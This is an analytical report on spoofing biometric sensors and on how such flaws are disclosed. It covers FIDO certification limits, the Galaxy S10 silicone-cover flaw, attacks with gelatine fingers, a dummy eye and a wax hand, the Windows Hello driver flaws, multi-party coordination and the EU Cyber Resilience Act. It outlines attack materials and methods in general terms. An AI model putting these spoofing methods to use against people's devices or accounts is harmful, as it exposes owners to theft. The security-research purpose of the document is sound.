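On 20 February 2019, FIDO Alliance (2019) announced that Samsung's Galaxy S10 and S10+, tested by iBeta, were the first products to receive a FIDO biometric certificate. FIDO's director said Samsung was positioning the phones as "the industry best practice". In April, a researcher unlocked an S10 with a printed copy of its owner's fingerprint, Biometric Update reported in *Hack of Samsung Galaxy S10 ultrasonic fingerprint sensor suggests no liveness detection*. FaceTec, which sells a competing technology, complained to ID Tech that the spoof had "undercut the trust" people placed in the standard.

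The spoof was consistent with the certificate. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018), published six months before the certificate, required a product to accept fewer than 20% of fakes for five of six Level A species (types of fake) and three of four Level B species. For the remaining species in each level, the limit was 50%. A sensor could therefore have passed while accepting one type of artificial finger nearly half the time.

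In October, a British customer put a cheap cover on a Samsung S10 and found that her husband's finger unlocked it. She thought the phone was faulty and called Samsung. A support agent inspected it remotely and "finally admitted it looked like a security breach", she told The Sun, as quoted by Threatpost. She had notified the vendor first, as a security researcher might, but through the customer helpline and with no agreement about when to go public.

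Samsung explained in its *Statement on Fingerprint Recognition Issue* (2019) that the sensor had recognised three-dimensional patterns on some silicone covers as the user's fingerprint. In *Is your Galaxy Note 10/S10 fingerprint reader safe?*, Mishra (2019) reported that the danger depended on how the owner had registered the finger. Samsung therefore told owners to remove such covers, delete their stored prints and register again.

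A spoof test could easily miss this problem, which involved neither a copied fingerprint nor an ordinary false match. In FIDO's test, volunteers register as the vendor instructs, and the laboratory then presents copies of their fingers. ISO does list registering a pattern common to many people as a special weakness of biometric systems. Under FIDO's 2025 rules, laboratories also check any protective covers that the developer permits, but those probably wouldn't include a cheap cover from an online shop.

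XDA Developers' *Samsung will fix Galaxy S10 flaw that let anyone bypass fingerprint unlock* (2019) covered the flaw on 17 October and reported a software fix on 23 October. Several operators acted before the fix. Biometric Update's *Update to fix in-display fingerprint biometrics vulnerability on Samsung Galaxy devices* reports that Bank of China and the payment company Alipay suspended fingerprint payments, NatWest stopped some Samsung users from downloading its app, and Nationwide warned customers to consider turning off fingerprint login.

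The FIDO Alliance certifies products. Under its current policy (FIDO Alliance, 2024), staff who learn of a possible problem investigate and decide whether the product needs a partial retest. If it does, the vendor gets at least 30 days' notice before FIDO suspends the certificate. FIDO removes a suspended product from its public list but doesn't announce the suspension. After more than 180 days of suspension, it can revoke the certificate with another 30 days' notice.

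If FIDO had given such notice on 17 October 2019, the suspension could have begun on 16 November, more than three weeks after Samsung's fix. It is unclear whether FIDO took any action over the S10, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a suspension under the current policy. FIDO tightened its general limit to 7% in August 2020 but gave no reason in its revision history, so the change may have been unrelated to Samsung.

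The 30 days' notice is a reasonable way to treat a vendor fairly, and it gives the vendor time to retest. But it is of little use to a bank that has to decide immediately whether to accept fingerprints, and the banks got their warning from a newspaper story instead.

### Reports from outsiders

The Biometrics Institute, an independent membership organisation, published guidance on spoofing in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics Institute offers biometric attack detection and liveness guidance*, the guidance includes questions to consider when choosing a product and recommendations for containing an incident. It is mainly for organisations that buy and run these systems.

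Researchers can also compare liveness detectors publicly through LivDet, a series of competitions that ISO cites. The organisers run detection software on a stored collection of real and fake samples. This makes comparison easy, but it doesn't show whether a particular phone accepts a particular fake. Research groups often release such collections only to people who sign a licence, partly because they contain real people's biometrics.

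FIDO's laboratories may give volunteers' biometric data to the vendor under an agreement, but not to other outsiders. If the vendor hasn't seen the data, the laboratory can use it again to retest the product after a software change. Secrecy protects the volunteers and also keeps the vendor from tuning its software to the test samples.

Some vendors also have a procedure for unsolicited vulnerability reports. IDEMIA, a French company that sells biometric systems, promises in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure policy* to acknowledge a report within three working days and assess it within a week. It accepts anonymous reports and credits finders who want credit, but pays no bounty. It promises not to take legal action against finders who follow its rules, which include publishing details only after IDEMIA confirms that it has finished the repair.

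Unlike Project Zero's policy, IDEMIA's sets no deadline. A finder whose spoof exploits missing hardware could wait forever, since IDEMIA might never finish a repair. The policy also forbids "physical testing" and "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". Its examples are tailgating and getting into offices, so IDEMIA probably didn't have spoofing tests in mind. But a researcher who wants to press a rubber finger onto a sensor can't be sure that the legal promise applies.

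FaceTec advertises a standing "spoof bounty program", according to a company description carried by ID Tech. A bounty lets outsiders try fakes that aren't on any laboratory's list. The programme's terms determine whether the public learns anything from it, because a vendor can pay for a spoof on condition that the finder keeps quiet.

### Should the recipes stay closed?

ISO requires the full test report to describe how the laboratory made the fakes, how much effort that took and how much of the method was already public. But it lets laboratories write summaries for general readers that "redact or generalize sensitive information", such as the composition of the fakes or weaknesses specific to one system. FIDO is stricter about the report itself, which a laboratory may give only to the vendor and FIDO, and which only the vendor may pass to anyone else.

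Secrecy makes attacks harder. ISO notes that attackers who know less than the laboratory, and choose fakes at random or because they are easy to make, will succeed less often than the worst-case rate. With the invented phone, an attacker who picked one of the 14 species at random would get in about 0.6% of the time. One who had read the report would choose the paper mask and get in 6.7% of the time, nearly eleven times as often. If the vendor can't repair the sensors already sold, attackers could keep that advantage for as long as the phones are in use.

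However, much of the general method is already public. FIDO publishes a list of example fakes, arranged by difficulty. The confidential report adds exact instructions for making the fakes and, more importantly, identifies which one works best on the tested product. That information would help a thief, but it would also help a bank decide whether to trust the product with payments.

The certificate gives only the level and the limit that the product met, so a bank can't use it to tell a sensor that accepted no fakes from one that accepted 10 of 150. A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor hands over the test report, but somebody choosing a phone in a shop can't. This is one reason consumer groups run their own tests with photographs.

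Laboratories could publish the highest rate at which each sensor accepted any one type of fake, without naming the type. Buyers could then tell the two sensors apart, and an attacker would still have to find out which of 14 fakes to use. ISO's redaction clause allows this, so the reasons for keeping the recipes secret don't justify withholding the scores.

Closed testing also depends on people outside the laboratories publishing spoofs. FIDO expects to reclassify attacks as easier when knowledge of them spreads, and laboratories can select an attack for the test once it drops from Level C to Level B. Without outside publication, the lists of fakes would probably fall further behind what attackers can do.

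The rules are hardest to defend when a product fails its test. FIDO keeps pending applications confidential and reports on its programme only in aggregate, without naming vendors. A company whose sensor fails can improve it and try again, which is the programme's purpose, but it can also abandon certification and sell the sensor anyway. The laboratory then knows of a working attack on a product in use, and there is no deadline by which anyone must tell the people who rely on it.

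## What happened when attacks on fingerprint, face, iris and vein systems were made public?

Unlike testing laboratories, which have to keep their spoofs confidential, independent researchers can show theirs to anyone, and some have done so on stage. Five attacks made public between 2002 and 2023 are documented well enough to compare who found them, roughly what they cost, how much the finder published and how vendors responded. In three of the five cases, it is unknown whether the finder warned the vendor first.

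### Gelatine fingers, 2002

Tsutomu Matsumoto's group at Yokohama National University made artificial fingers out of gelatine and tried them on 11 fingerprint readers. Matsumoto's 2002 paper, *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers*, reported that all 11 accepted them at "extremely high rates". The group also made fingers from silicone rubber mixed with carbon so that they conducted electricity. Nine of the readers accepted those. The other two were optical readers that seemed to check the colour of the finger.

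Some of the moulds came from people pressing their fingers into a soft material, which requires a cooperative victim. Others came from prints left on glass, which was more worrying, as Lemos (2002) explained in *This hacker's got the gummy touch* on the technology site CNET. He quoted Schneier's estimate that the ingredients cost $10 and could be prepared in a home kitchen.

Matsumoto published the method along with the results. It is unknown whether he first told the companies that made the 11 readers, but the year before, he had written an article called *What will you do if you find a particular weakness of a security technology?* In 2002 he proposed a discussion of how to disclose such findings, based partly on the responses he had received. He also argued that manufacturers should publish their own tests so that users could understand what they were buying.

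Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the fingerprint company Digital Persona, told Lemos that none of this was a great surprise. He called the process "fairly elaborate" and pointed out that an attacker using it steals one person's fingerprint at a time, whereas some software flaws give broad access. He is right about the scale, but that doesn't help a person whose fingerprint has been copied.

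Bjorn also listed checks that a fingerprint reader could use as defences: temperature, electrical resistance, colour change and perhaps a pulse. But each extra check would turn away more genuine users, and companies "just want to have a very quick tap". He said that manufacturers had researched many ways to improve security and were waiting for their customers to ask for them. If that was true of the industry generally, a private report from Matsumoto would have achieved very little, because the manufacturers already knew about the weakness and their customers didn't.

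### Touch ID, 2013

Apple introduced its Touch ID fingerprint sensor with the iPhone 5s in September 2013 and called it a "convenient and highly secure way to access your phone" (Tom's Hardware, *How Did Chaos Computer Club Reportedly Hack Apple's TouchID?*). Jan Krissler, a German biometrics researcher known as starbug, bypassed it within 24 hours of the phone's launch in Germany, according to Tyson (2018), *Palm vein security bypassed using wax hand models*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association to which Krissler belongs, announced the result on 22 September.

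Chaos Computer Club (2013) published a video and complete instructions for copying a fingerprint from a glass surface, and said that almost every household would have the materials. The club later added a correction saying that the published process had turned out to be "somewhat unreliable" because the ridges on the fake were too shallow, so it had switched to a better mould and posted a longer video. The new mould needed supplies from an electronics hobby shop and was very similar to one that Lemos had described eleven years earlier in his account of Matsumoto's work.

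The general method was already public. Tom's Hardware dates the club's own version to October 2004. Krissler said Apple's sensor just had a higher resolution than earlier ones, so he had to raise the resolution of the fake. The new information was that an old attack still worked on a new phone, which anyone who had read the old instructions could have discovered by buying the phone and trying it. An embargo would have kept very little from attackers, but it would have left the phone's first buyers with only Apple's description to rely on.

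It is unknown whether the club told Apple about the attack before making it public. Even if it did, Apple would have had almost no time to act. It is also unclear whether Apple changed the sensor's software in response, though Apple kept Touch ID in later phones.

The club concluded from its experiment that nobody should use fingerprints to secure anything. Its spokesman, Frank Rieger, called biometrics a technology for "oppression and control". The experiment showed only that someone with a good print, the right materials and some skill can open the phone. Whether the owner should stop using the sensor depends on the alternative. A long passcode would be safer against this attack, but some owners would switch to a four-digit code that a bystander can read over their shoulder, or leave the phone without a lock.

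### The Galaxy S8's iris scanner, 2017

Samsung advertised the iris scanner on its Galaxy S8 as "one of the safest ways to keep your phone locked", according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Defeat Samsung Galaxy S8 Iris Scanner*. On 23 May 2017 Chaos Computer Club (2017) released a video of the phone unlocking for a dummy eye, which consisted of a printed infrared photograph with a contact lens on top to imitate the curve of a real eye. The phone was by far the most expensive item the hackers had to buy. (They added that they had got their best results with Samsung's own laser printers.)

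The club described the method in a few paragraphs without step-by-step instructions, as it had for Touch ID, though the attack had so few steps that there was little to withhold. As with Touch ID, it is unknown whether the club gave any private notice. The statement named two companies the club could have notified: Samsung, and Princeton Identity, which had made the iris recognition technology.

Samsung replied by the next morning that it was aware of the issue and had developed the scanner "through rigorous testing" to prevent attacks, including attacks with images of a person's iris. *The CCC finds a way to trick the Galaxy S8's iris scanner* (Josh L., 2017) carried the full statement, which ended with a promise to act as quickly as possible "if there is a potential vulnerability". The "if" was odd, since the club had released its video a day earlier. Samsung may well have tested flat pictures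 of eyes but not one with a contact lens on it, in which case both the company and the club were telling the truth about their results.

Josh L. thought owners had little to fear, because a stranger was unlikely to have a high-resolution close-up of their iris. The club had already said that Krissler had shown that a good camera with a 200 mm lens could take a suitable picture from up to five metres away. But that finding came from an earlier talk about iris recognition in general, and the club didn't claim that he had unlocked an S8 with a picture taken from that distance. The attack was plainly practical for a partner or colleague who could get close, but it was only plausible, not proven, for a stranger across the street.

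The timing did help users, because Samsung had announced that it would connect the scanner to its payment system, Samsung Pay. A successful fake would then let an attacker make payments as well as unlock the phone. The club advised anyone who cared about their data, or who wanted to pay by phone, to use a PIN. Owners could do that the same day, without waiting for Samsung to fix the scanner. It is unclear whether Samsung ever made the scanner reject this kind of fake.

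### Vein readers, 2018

A vein reader uses infrared light to record the pattern of blood vessels in a hand or finger. People don't leave their vein patterns on drinking glasses, so these readers had a reputation for high security. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used them at its new headquarters in Berlin. On 27 December 2018, Krissler and Julian Albrecht showed at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in Leipzig that a wax model of a hand could fool a vein reader. Their attack worked on readers from Fujitsu and Hitachi, which Tyson says made up 95% of the market.

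The materials were cheap, but the work was slow. Motherboard's *Hackers Make A Fake Hand To Beat Vein Authentication* reported that the pair took more than 2,500 photographs over 30 days with a modified camera before they had an image that worked. Krissler thought a picture from five metres would be good enough and suggested that an attacker might get one at a press conference.

In this case the finders contacted the vendors, apparently before the talk, but it isn't clear how long before. Krissler told Motherboard that they had presented the work to Hitachi employees and that Fujitsu had not replied at any length. Neither company answered Motherboard's questions. Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof biometric palm vein recognition system with inexpensive fake* says instead that both declined to comment. Once the attack was public, Fujitsu gave the German news site Heise Online a statement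 that, according to Tyson, questioned whether the attack was practical outside a laboratory.

The demonstration gave Fujitsu's objection some support, because the speakers had to put one of the scanners under a table to shield it from the lights in the hall. But the attack did work outside a laboratory, in a crowded lecture hall. One live demonstration can't show how often it would work on a reader beside an office door.

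The speakers' slides, published as Julian and starbug, *Venenerkennung hacken* ("hacking vein recognition"), show the stages of the attack and list what affects the photographs, such as the lens and the light source, but don't give a full recipe. This omission matters more than a similar one would have for Touch ID, because most of the work in the vein attack was a month of trial and error. Somebody with only the slides would have to repeat part of that work, which they could skip if they had the exact settings. The slides also cite three published methods for telling live veins from fake ones. There is no public record that either vendor adopted one of them, or that anybody warned the BND and other operators directly.

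### Windows Hello fingerprint readers, 2023

The most recent of these attacks began when Microsoft's Offensive Research and Security Engineering team hired the security company Blackwing Intelligence to evaluate the three leading fingerprint sensors built into laptops, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Blackwing got past the fingerprint login on all three machines, which SecurityWeek identifies as a Dell Inspiron 15 with a Goodix sensor, a Lenovo ThinkPad T14s with a Synaptics sensor and Microsoft's own Surface Pro X with an ELAN sensor. The hardware for the attacks was a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, and the main expense was the expert labour needed to work out how the sensors communicated.

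Blackwing bypassed fingerprint login on Dell, Lenovo and Surface machines without using a fake finger. The sensors in these machines compare fingerprints on their own chip and then send the result to the laptop. The laptop therefore has to verify that the message comes from the real sensor, and that the stored fingerprint belongs to the person whose account it opens. On the Dell and Lenovo machines, an attacker who had the laptop could register their own finger under the owner's identity, and the sensor would then correctly report a match. On the Surface, the attacker could unplug the keyboard that contains the sensor and connect another device, according to OODA Loop.

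Microsoft created the Secure Device Connection Protocol to protect this communication. Blackwing praised its design but found that two of the three laptops didn't have it switched on. The Dell sensor had a different problem. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-50430 Detail* (2023), the sensor didn't follow the protocol when somebody registered a finger through Linux instead of Windows, and it accepted an instruction to use the Windows fingerprint database without checking who had sent it.

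Blackwing presented its findings at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference, in October 2023 and then described them in a technical blog post. The CVE record for the Goodix flaw appeared on 9 December, and Tenable's *CVE-2023-50430* (2023) lists Blackwing's post as its reference. Synaptics (2024) issued an advisory the following January for its drivers from before 1 December. These drivers, the software that connects a sensor to the computer, derived an encryption key from fixed facts about the computer, so an attacker who had the machine might recover the key and add a fingerprint. Synaptics rated the flaw 5.2 out of 10.

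Dell's *DSA-2023-461* lists fixes for flaws in all three sensor makers' drivers. Dell released the first fix on 28 December 2023, 19 days after the Goodix flaw entered the public catalogue, and the last on 20 February 2024, 73 days after it did. The Inspiron 15 family, which included Blackwing's test machine, received its updates between 16 January and 1 February.

The test was commissioned by Microsoft, yet it became public before the fixes were out. Microsoft couldn't write Goodix's driver, and it is unclear when Dell, Lenovo and the sensor makers learned of the findings. They may have had plenty of warning and been slow, or they may have heard late. The delay probably did limited harm because the attack requires physical possession of the laptop, but owners rely on the login for protection when someone else has their laptop.

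### Why did the laptops get fixes?

Of the five cases, Blackwing's was the only one that clearly led to a fix and the only one in which a vendor had invited the test. The invitation may not explain the fix, because Blackwing also found a different kind of flaw. The laptops accepted messages without a necessary check, which a new driver can add. The gelatine fingers, the dummy eye and the wax hand all gave a sensor a convincing copy of the trait it was built to measure.

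Two other cases suggest that the kind of flaw matters more than whether the researchers were invited, although a handful of cases can't settle this. CyberArk apparently acted on its own initiative when it fooled Windows Hello's face check with a fake camera in 2021, and the flaw still got a CVE number and a patch. Krissler and Albrecht showed their vein attack to Hitachi privately, but no fix is publicly known.

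A plausible reason is that software can refuse an unauthenticated message with near certainty, but to refuse a gelatine finger, the system needs a measurement that distinguishes gelatine from skin, and the sensor may not take one. Even if it does, the vendor still faces the trade-off that Bjorn described. A software update can sometimes fix a sensing problem, though. Samsung used one to stop the Galaxy S10 from accepting strangers' fingers through a silicone cover.

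Testers invited by a vendor have its cooperation and less reason to fear a lawsuit, and the vendor can hardly dismiss a result it has paid for. But the vendor decides what to test. Blackwing's published findings don't show whether a gelatine finger would have worked on the same three laptops. Apple and Samsung would have been unlikely to commission a press release telling customers to go back to PINs.

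The company that issues the invitation also matters. Microsoft had an interest in exposing its suppliers' mistakes because customers would blame Windows Hello for them. A sensor maker testing its own product has less reason to want the results published. The arrangement would be harder to copy for a vein reader on an office door, because no larger company's name is attached to the login.

### What a public demonstration adds

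A private report works well if the vendor didn't know about the problem and can fix it. In several of these cases the vendor probably knew already, or could easily have known, and had no quick fix. But people deciding whether to buy the product, switch it on or connect it to their bank account didn't know about the problem.

A demonstration is easier to understand than an error rate. Someone who doesn't know what a 7% limit on accepted fakes means can understand a video of a phone unlocking when shown a photograph of an eye. A demonstration also contradicts a specific advertisement, such as Samsung's claim to offer one of the safest ways to lock a phone, which makes it awkward for the company to say nothing. Samsung replied in about a day. Fujitsu barely replied to the researchers in private, but it answered a journalist once the story was public.

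One public demonstration can also warn companies whose products were not tested. Matsumoto tested 11 readers, but his result was a warning to everyone who made optical or electrical fingerprint sensors, including companies he had never heard of. To warn them privately, he would have had to find and write to them all.

There is much less evidence that demonstrations improve products. Schneier argued that publicity makes software companies fix flaws, and Project Zero's record gives some support for this. But Matsumoto published an attack on fingerprint sensors in 2002, the Chaos Computer Club published one in 2004, and a closely related attack still unlocked the newest iPhone in 2013. The club said by then that its process had worked, with small changes, on most fingerprint sensors on the market.

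A phone maker with millions of sensors already in use can't end the embarrassment of a flaw with a patch, as a software company can, so it may do better to issue a reassuring statement and wait for the story to pass. Publicity may still have affected the next generation of hardware. Apple's sensor required a finer copy of the fingerprint than earlier sensors did, and the club's first published recipe for it didn't work reliably. But the improvement, whatever caused it, delayed the attackers by only about a day.

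### What a demonstration can't prove

A video of a successful attack proves that the attack can work but gives almost no information about how often it does. Suppose a fake finger unlocks a phone on one try in 20. Someone who films 50 independent tries has about a 92% chance of recording at least one success, and can post only that one. A thief with the same fake who gets five tries before the phone requires a passcode has only about a 23% chance of unlocking it. The fake's 5% success rate per try would be within FIDO's 7% limit.

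The viewer also can't see what happened before the camera started. The owner might have registered the finger carelessly, leaving the phone with a poor template that many things would match. If the phone's software updates the template after each successful login, earlier tries with the fake might also have changed the template to match it better. A finder can produce a misleading video this way without meaning to.

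Outsiders can rule out some of these problems. Heise supplied the iPhone for the Chaos Computer Club's test, so viewers didn't have to trust a phone the club had chosen and prepared. A live audience makes failures harder to hide, and that is how people learned about the scanner under the table. Neither safeguard shows how often an attack succeeds. Of the four spoofing cases, only Matsumoto's included systematic tests across many devices, and his work is still the most useful for judging how serious the weakness was.

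Publishing the method solves the problem more thoroughly because other people can try it, and it also exposes the finder's own mistakes. The Chaos Computer Club had said that household materials were enough to fool Touch ID, but after publishing the instructions it had to admit that they didn't work very well. If it had released only the video, the claim about household materials might have stood. With the vein readers, by contrast, an outsider who wants to check Fujitsu's claim about laboratory conditions must first reconstruct the details missing from the slides.

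Finders face an awkward choice about what to publish, because the details that let a sceptic check an attack can also help a thief repeat it. But some of the most useful details don't help a thief. A finder can state how many tries failed, how the owner registered, where the copied trait came from and which software the device was running without explaining how to make the fake. The videos and statements in these cases mostly left such details out.

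The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Finder | Cost | Vendor told first? | What the finder published | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelatine fingers, 2002 | Matsumoto's group | About $10 of ingredients | Unknown | Method and test results | Digital Persona said it was no great surprise and that defences existed |
| Touch ID, 2013 | Chaos Computer Club | Household and hobby-shop materials | Unknown | Full instructions, later corrected, and videos | Unclear; Apple kept Touch ID in later phones |
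| Galaxy S8 iris scanner, 2017 | Chaos Computer Club | Less than the price of the phone | Unknown | Short description and video | Samsung defended its testing and promised to act on any vulnerability |
| Vein readers, 2018 | Krissler and Albrecht | Cheap materials and about a month's work | Apparently yes, date unknown | Live demonstration and slides without exact settings | Fujitsu doubted that it was practical; Hitachi staff saw the work privately |
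| Windows Hello fingerprint readers, 2023 | Blackwing, at Microsoft's request | A Raspberry Pi 4 and extensive expert labour | Microsoft yes; the other companies unknown | Conference talk and technical write-up | Synaptics issued an advisory; Dell released driver fixes from December 2023 to February 2024 |

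## Who has to be told, and what does the law require?

Microsoft commissioned Blackwing's test, but it couldn't write the driver for another company's fingerprint sensor. Most biometric checks similarly depend on several companies. Someone who finds a flaw and tells only one of them may reach a company that can do little about it, but each additional company told might leak it. The law mostly lets the finder decide whom to tell and puts its duties on manufacturers. Since September 2026, companies that sell connected products in the EU have had to report certain flaws to the authorities within 24 hours.

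### The companies behind one selfie

Suppose a bank lets people open an account by taking a selfie in its app with their phone's camera. A software development kit (SDK), code that a biometrics company licenses to app developers, checks that the picture shows a live person and compares the face with the photo on an identity card. A contractor built the kit into the app. The bank chooses the settings and decides whether to open the account. A certifier such as the FIDO Alliance may have approved the kit, and a financial regulator supervises the bank.

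If a researcher gets a fake face past this check, each party can do something different about it.

| Party | What it can do on receiving notice | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone maker | Help apps confirm that a picture came from the real camera; add a depth sensor to the next model | Add hardware to phones already sold |
| Kit vendor | Improve the liveness detector; block fake cameras; warn its customers | Make customers install the new version |
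| App developer | Ship the new kit; refuse logins from old versions of the app | Repair the kit itself |
| Bank (operator) | Raise the threshold; add a second factor; send people to a branch; switch the feature off | See how the kit works inside |
| Certifier | Retest the kit; suspend its certificate; add the attack to later tests | Protect existing accounts |
| Regulator | Press the bank to act; warn other banks | Write a fix |
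| People whose faces are used | Choose another login; watch their accounts | Change their faces |

The people in the last row may not be customers. A fraudster can use a victim's face to open an account at a bank the victim has never dealt with, and then the victim has no feature to turn off.

The bank can usually act first because it doesn't need to understand the attack. Suppose a stricter liveness threshold would cut the share of fakes accepted from 7% to 2% but raise the share of genuine applicants rejected from 1% to 6%. With 10,000 genuine selfies a day, the bank would reject 500 more people daily and need staff to check them by hand. It might accept that for two weeks while the vendor works on a fix, but probably not permanently. An airport could similarly post an officer beside a face-recognition gate.

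The kit vendor can make a more lasting fix, at least against false feeds. Incode, which sells identity checks, hired the security firm SocialProof to attack its product more than 110 times, according to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*. Injection attacks worked repeatedly against the browser version, but Incode corrected the problems and passed a retest. Incode published these results itself, but they fit the pattern of the Windows Hello cases, where software could block false data.

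It isn't always clear which company should make the repair. Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium explained at a FIDO conference in October 2026 that a fake can enter through the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote server that makes the decision. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports that he said vendors disagree about how much of this path is their responsibility. A finder could therefore report a working attack to the kit vendor and be told that the bank is responsible.

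### Eight apps and five software kits

The security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months looking for ways to get deepfakes and synthetic identities past the checks in eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric kits for Android phones. They released their results in early November 2026. Every app and kit failed against at least one technique, according to *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026).

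In a short account, Laskov names no products and doesn't mention any warning to the companies. The researchers may have spent part of those eight months waiting for fixes, or the companies may have learned of the attacks from the talk. It is also unclear whether the eight apps used the five kits, how often the attacks worked, and whether the attacker needed a modified phone.

If each of the five kits had 40 customers, up to 200 companies would need to know about the attacks, although the researchers tested only eight apps. Only the kit vendors know who all the customers are, so the researchers would have to rely on them to pass on a warning. Leaving the kits unnamed in public gives attackers less help, but then a bank can't tell whether its supplier was one of the five.

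Other cases show how widely a problem can spread through a shared component. In 2022 Symantec found that five banking apps using the same identity kit might have leaked more than 300,000 digital fingerprints, according to TechRadar's *Mobile banking apps reportedly leaked thousands of digital fingerprints*. This was a data leak, not a spoof, but the login credentials left in the kit could have exposed every app that used it. *The Biometric AuthToken Heist*, a 2025 conference talk about flaws in how Android phones handle a successful biometric login, described an attack that worked on eight phones from seven manufacturers.

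The security company Ostorlab scanned 2,686 mobile banking apps and found at least one vulnerable third-party component in 41.1% of them. Its scanner also bypassed the biometric login in 35.1% of the Android apps, as TechRadar's *Over half of Android and iOS banking apps have serious security flaws* reported. An automated scan may overstate how many of these flaws a thief could use. But even if half of them were unusable, a finder who wanted a separate embargo with each bank would have to negotiate hundreds.

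### More help, more chances of a leak

The usual guidance for such cases is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams. The document distinguishes upstream vendors, which supply a component, from downstream vendors, which build it into their own products. Companies at the same level are peers. In the bank's case, the kit vendor is upstream of the app developer and a peer of rival kit vendors.

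FIRST advises companies to know their suppliers and customers before anything goes wrong, agree on a timetable early, and encrypt what they send each other. A coordinator can contact companies that the finder doesn't know about. If several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead. Groups that share confidential reports can expel a member who leaks.

These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. Suppose each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking the details during an embargo. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five organisations, 23% with 13 (one for each of the apps and kits in the fintech research) and 64% with 50. Each extra organisation also tends to add less to the defence, because the kit vendor can repair the product for everyone, while the fiftieth bank can protect only its own customers.

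Telling too few vendors can also leave products exposed. FIRST gives the example of "httpoxy", a flaw in a common way for web servers to pass requests to other programs. Somebody discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked whether it affected all the similar products. In the 15 years before an attack appeared in 2016, only some vendors were told, which left most of the others exposed. A wider investigation after the attack produced 14 CVE numbers.

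Competing vendors also need to coordinate their releases, because one company's fix can reveal the same flaw in the others' products. If one kit vendor announced that its new version blocked a certain kind of fake camera, attackers would try that camera on the other kits.

Sometimes the maintainer of the flawed code can't be reached. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, describes seven flaws in FatFs, a file-handling library built into security cameras, drones and other devices. Its maintainer didn't respond, so every company using the library has to repair its own copy.

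The leak calculation assumes that everyone receives the same information, but they don't need to. The kit vendor needs enough detail to reproduce the attack. A bank can add a second factor knowing only that the selfie check is unreliable, and a leak of that warning would help a thief much less than a leak of the method.

### Naming the product before the flaw

Project Zero names affected products within about a week of reporting a flaw. It aims to shorten the upstream patch gap, such as the delay between a kit vendor's fix and a bank's next app update. Willis hoped that early notice would prompt companies that use a component to talk to its supplier. It would also let outsiders measure the time between the first report and a fix reaching a user's device.

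FIRST had already described a similar middle way between private reporting and full disclosure, in which a finder or vendor announces the product, the worst possible impact and the date of the full advisory, but not the type of flaw. In April 2016 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave five days' warning that serious fixes were coming. Under a 90-day deadline, Project Zero's announcement gives downstream companies about 83 days' notice. That will fall to about 23 days when the deadline drops to 30 in 2028.

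Willis acknowledged that the announcements would bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply users directly, because they have no downstream companies that need the warning. He argued that these vendors were now a minority of those his team reported to.

Early naming would have helped customers of the five biometric kits. A bank that saw its supplier on a list could ask what was wrong and tighten its checks in the meantime. However, attackers learn more from a product's name when the product does only one thing. A flaw in Windows could be anywhere in millions of lines of code, but from a public notice about a liveness detector, attackers can infer fairly clearly that some fake gets past it. They still have to discover which fake, which could take weeks if it is an elaborate mask but only a few minutes if it is a printed photograph.

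### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Most of it will apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. It submits these reports through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too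 long to tell users, the CSIRT may do so instead.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* explains who has to report. The duty covers products sold before the Act, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it, so a bank that publishes an app under its own name is probably both a manufacturer and an operator. If attackers exploit a flaw in a licensed kit, the maker of the finished product must report it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

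The Act does not cover software that runs on a remote server unless the software supports a covered product. A selfie check in a web browser might therefore fall outside the reporting duty that applies to the same check in an app.

Leaks are a problem under the Act, as they are for FIRST. The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional cases it can wait, for example while the parties are still coordinating disclosure. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

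### Does the rule cover a spoof?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention spoofs, but the Act's preamble lists weaknesses in identification and authentication functions among the flaws that attackers exploit. A phone that unlocks for a photograph of its owner would therefore probably have a vulnerability under the Act. A manufacturer could answer, as Motorola did to Which?, that face unlock is mainly a convenience, but the word "susceptibility" makes that argument harder to win.

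The manufacturer's reporting deadline starts running only when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A finder's report does not start it, and the preamble exempts flaws discovered through good-faith testing. The reporting duty would therefore not have covered the gelatine fingers, the dummy eye or the wax hand. It could apply if a thief opened a stolen phone with a photograph, but the manufacturer might never find out, because the phone would record an ordinary successful login.

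Injection attacks should produce evidence more often. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* covers an MIT Technology Review investigation of 22 Telegram channels. Sellers offered fake-camera software and stolen biometric data, and promised that their tools worked against the crypto exchange Binance and the banks BBVA and Revolut. All three companies said they knew about such bypasses.

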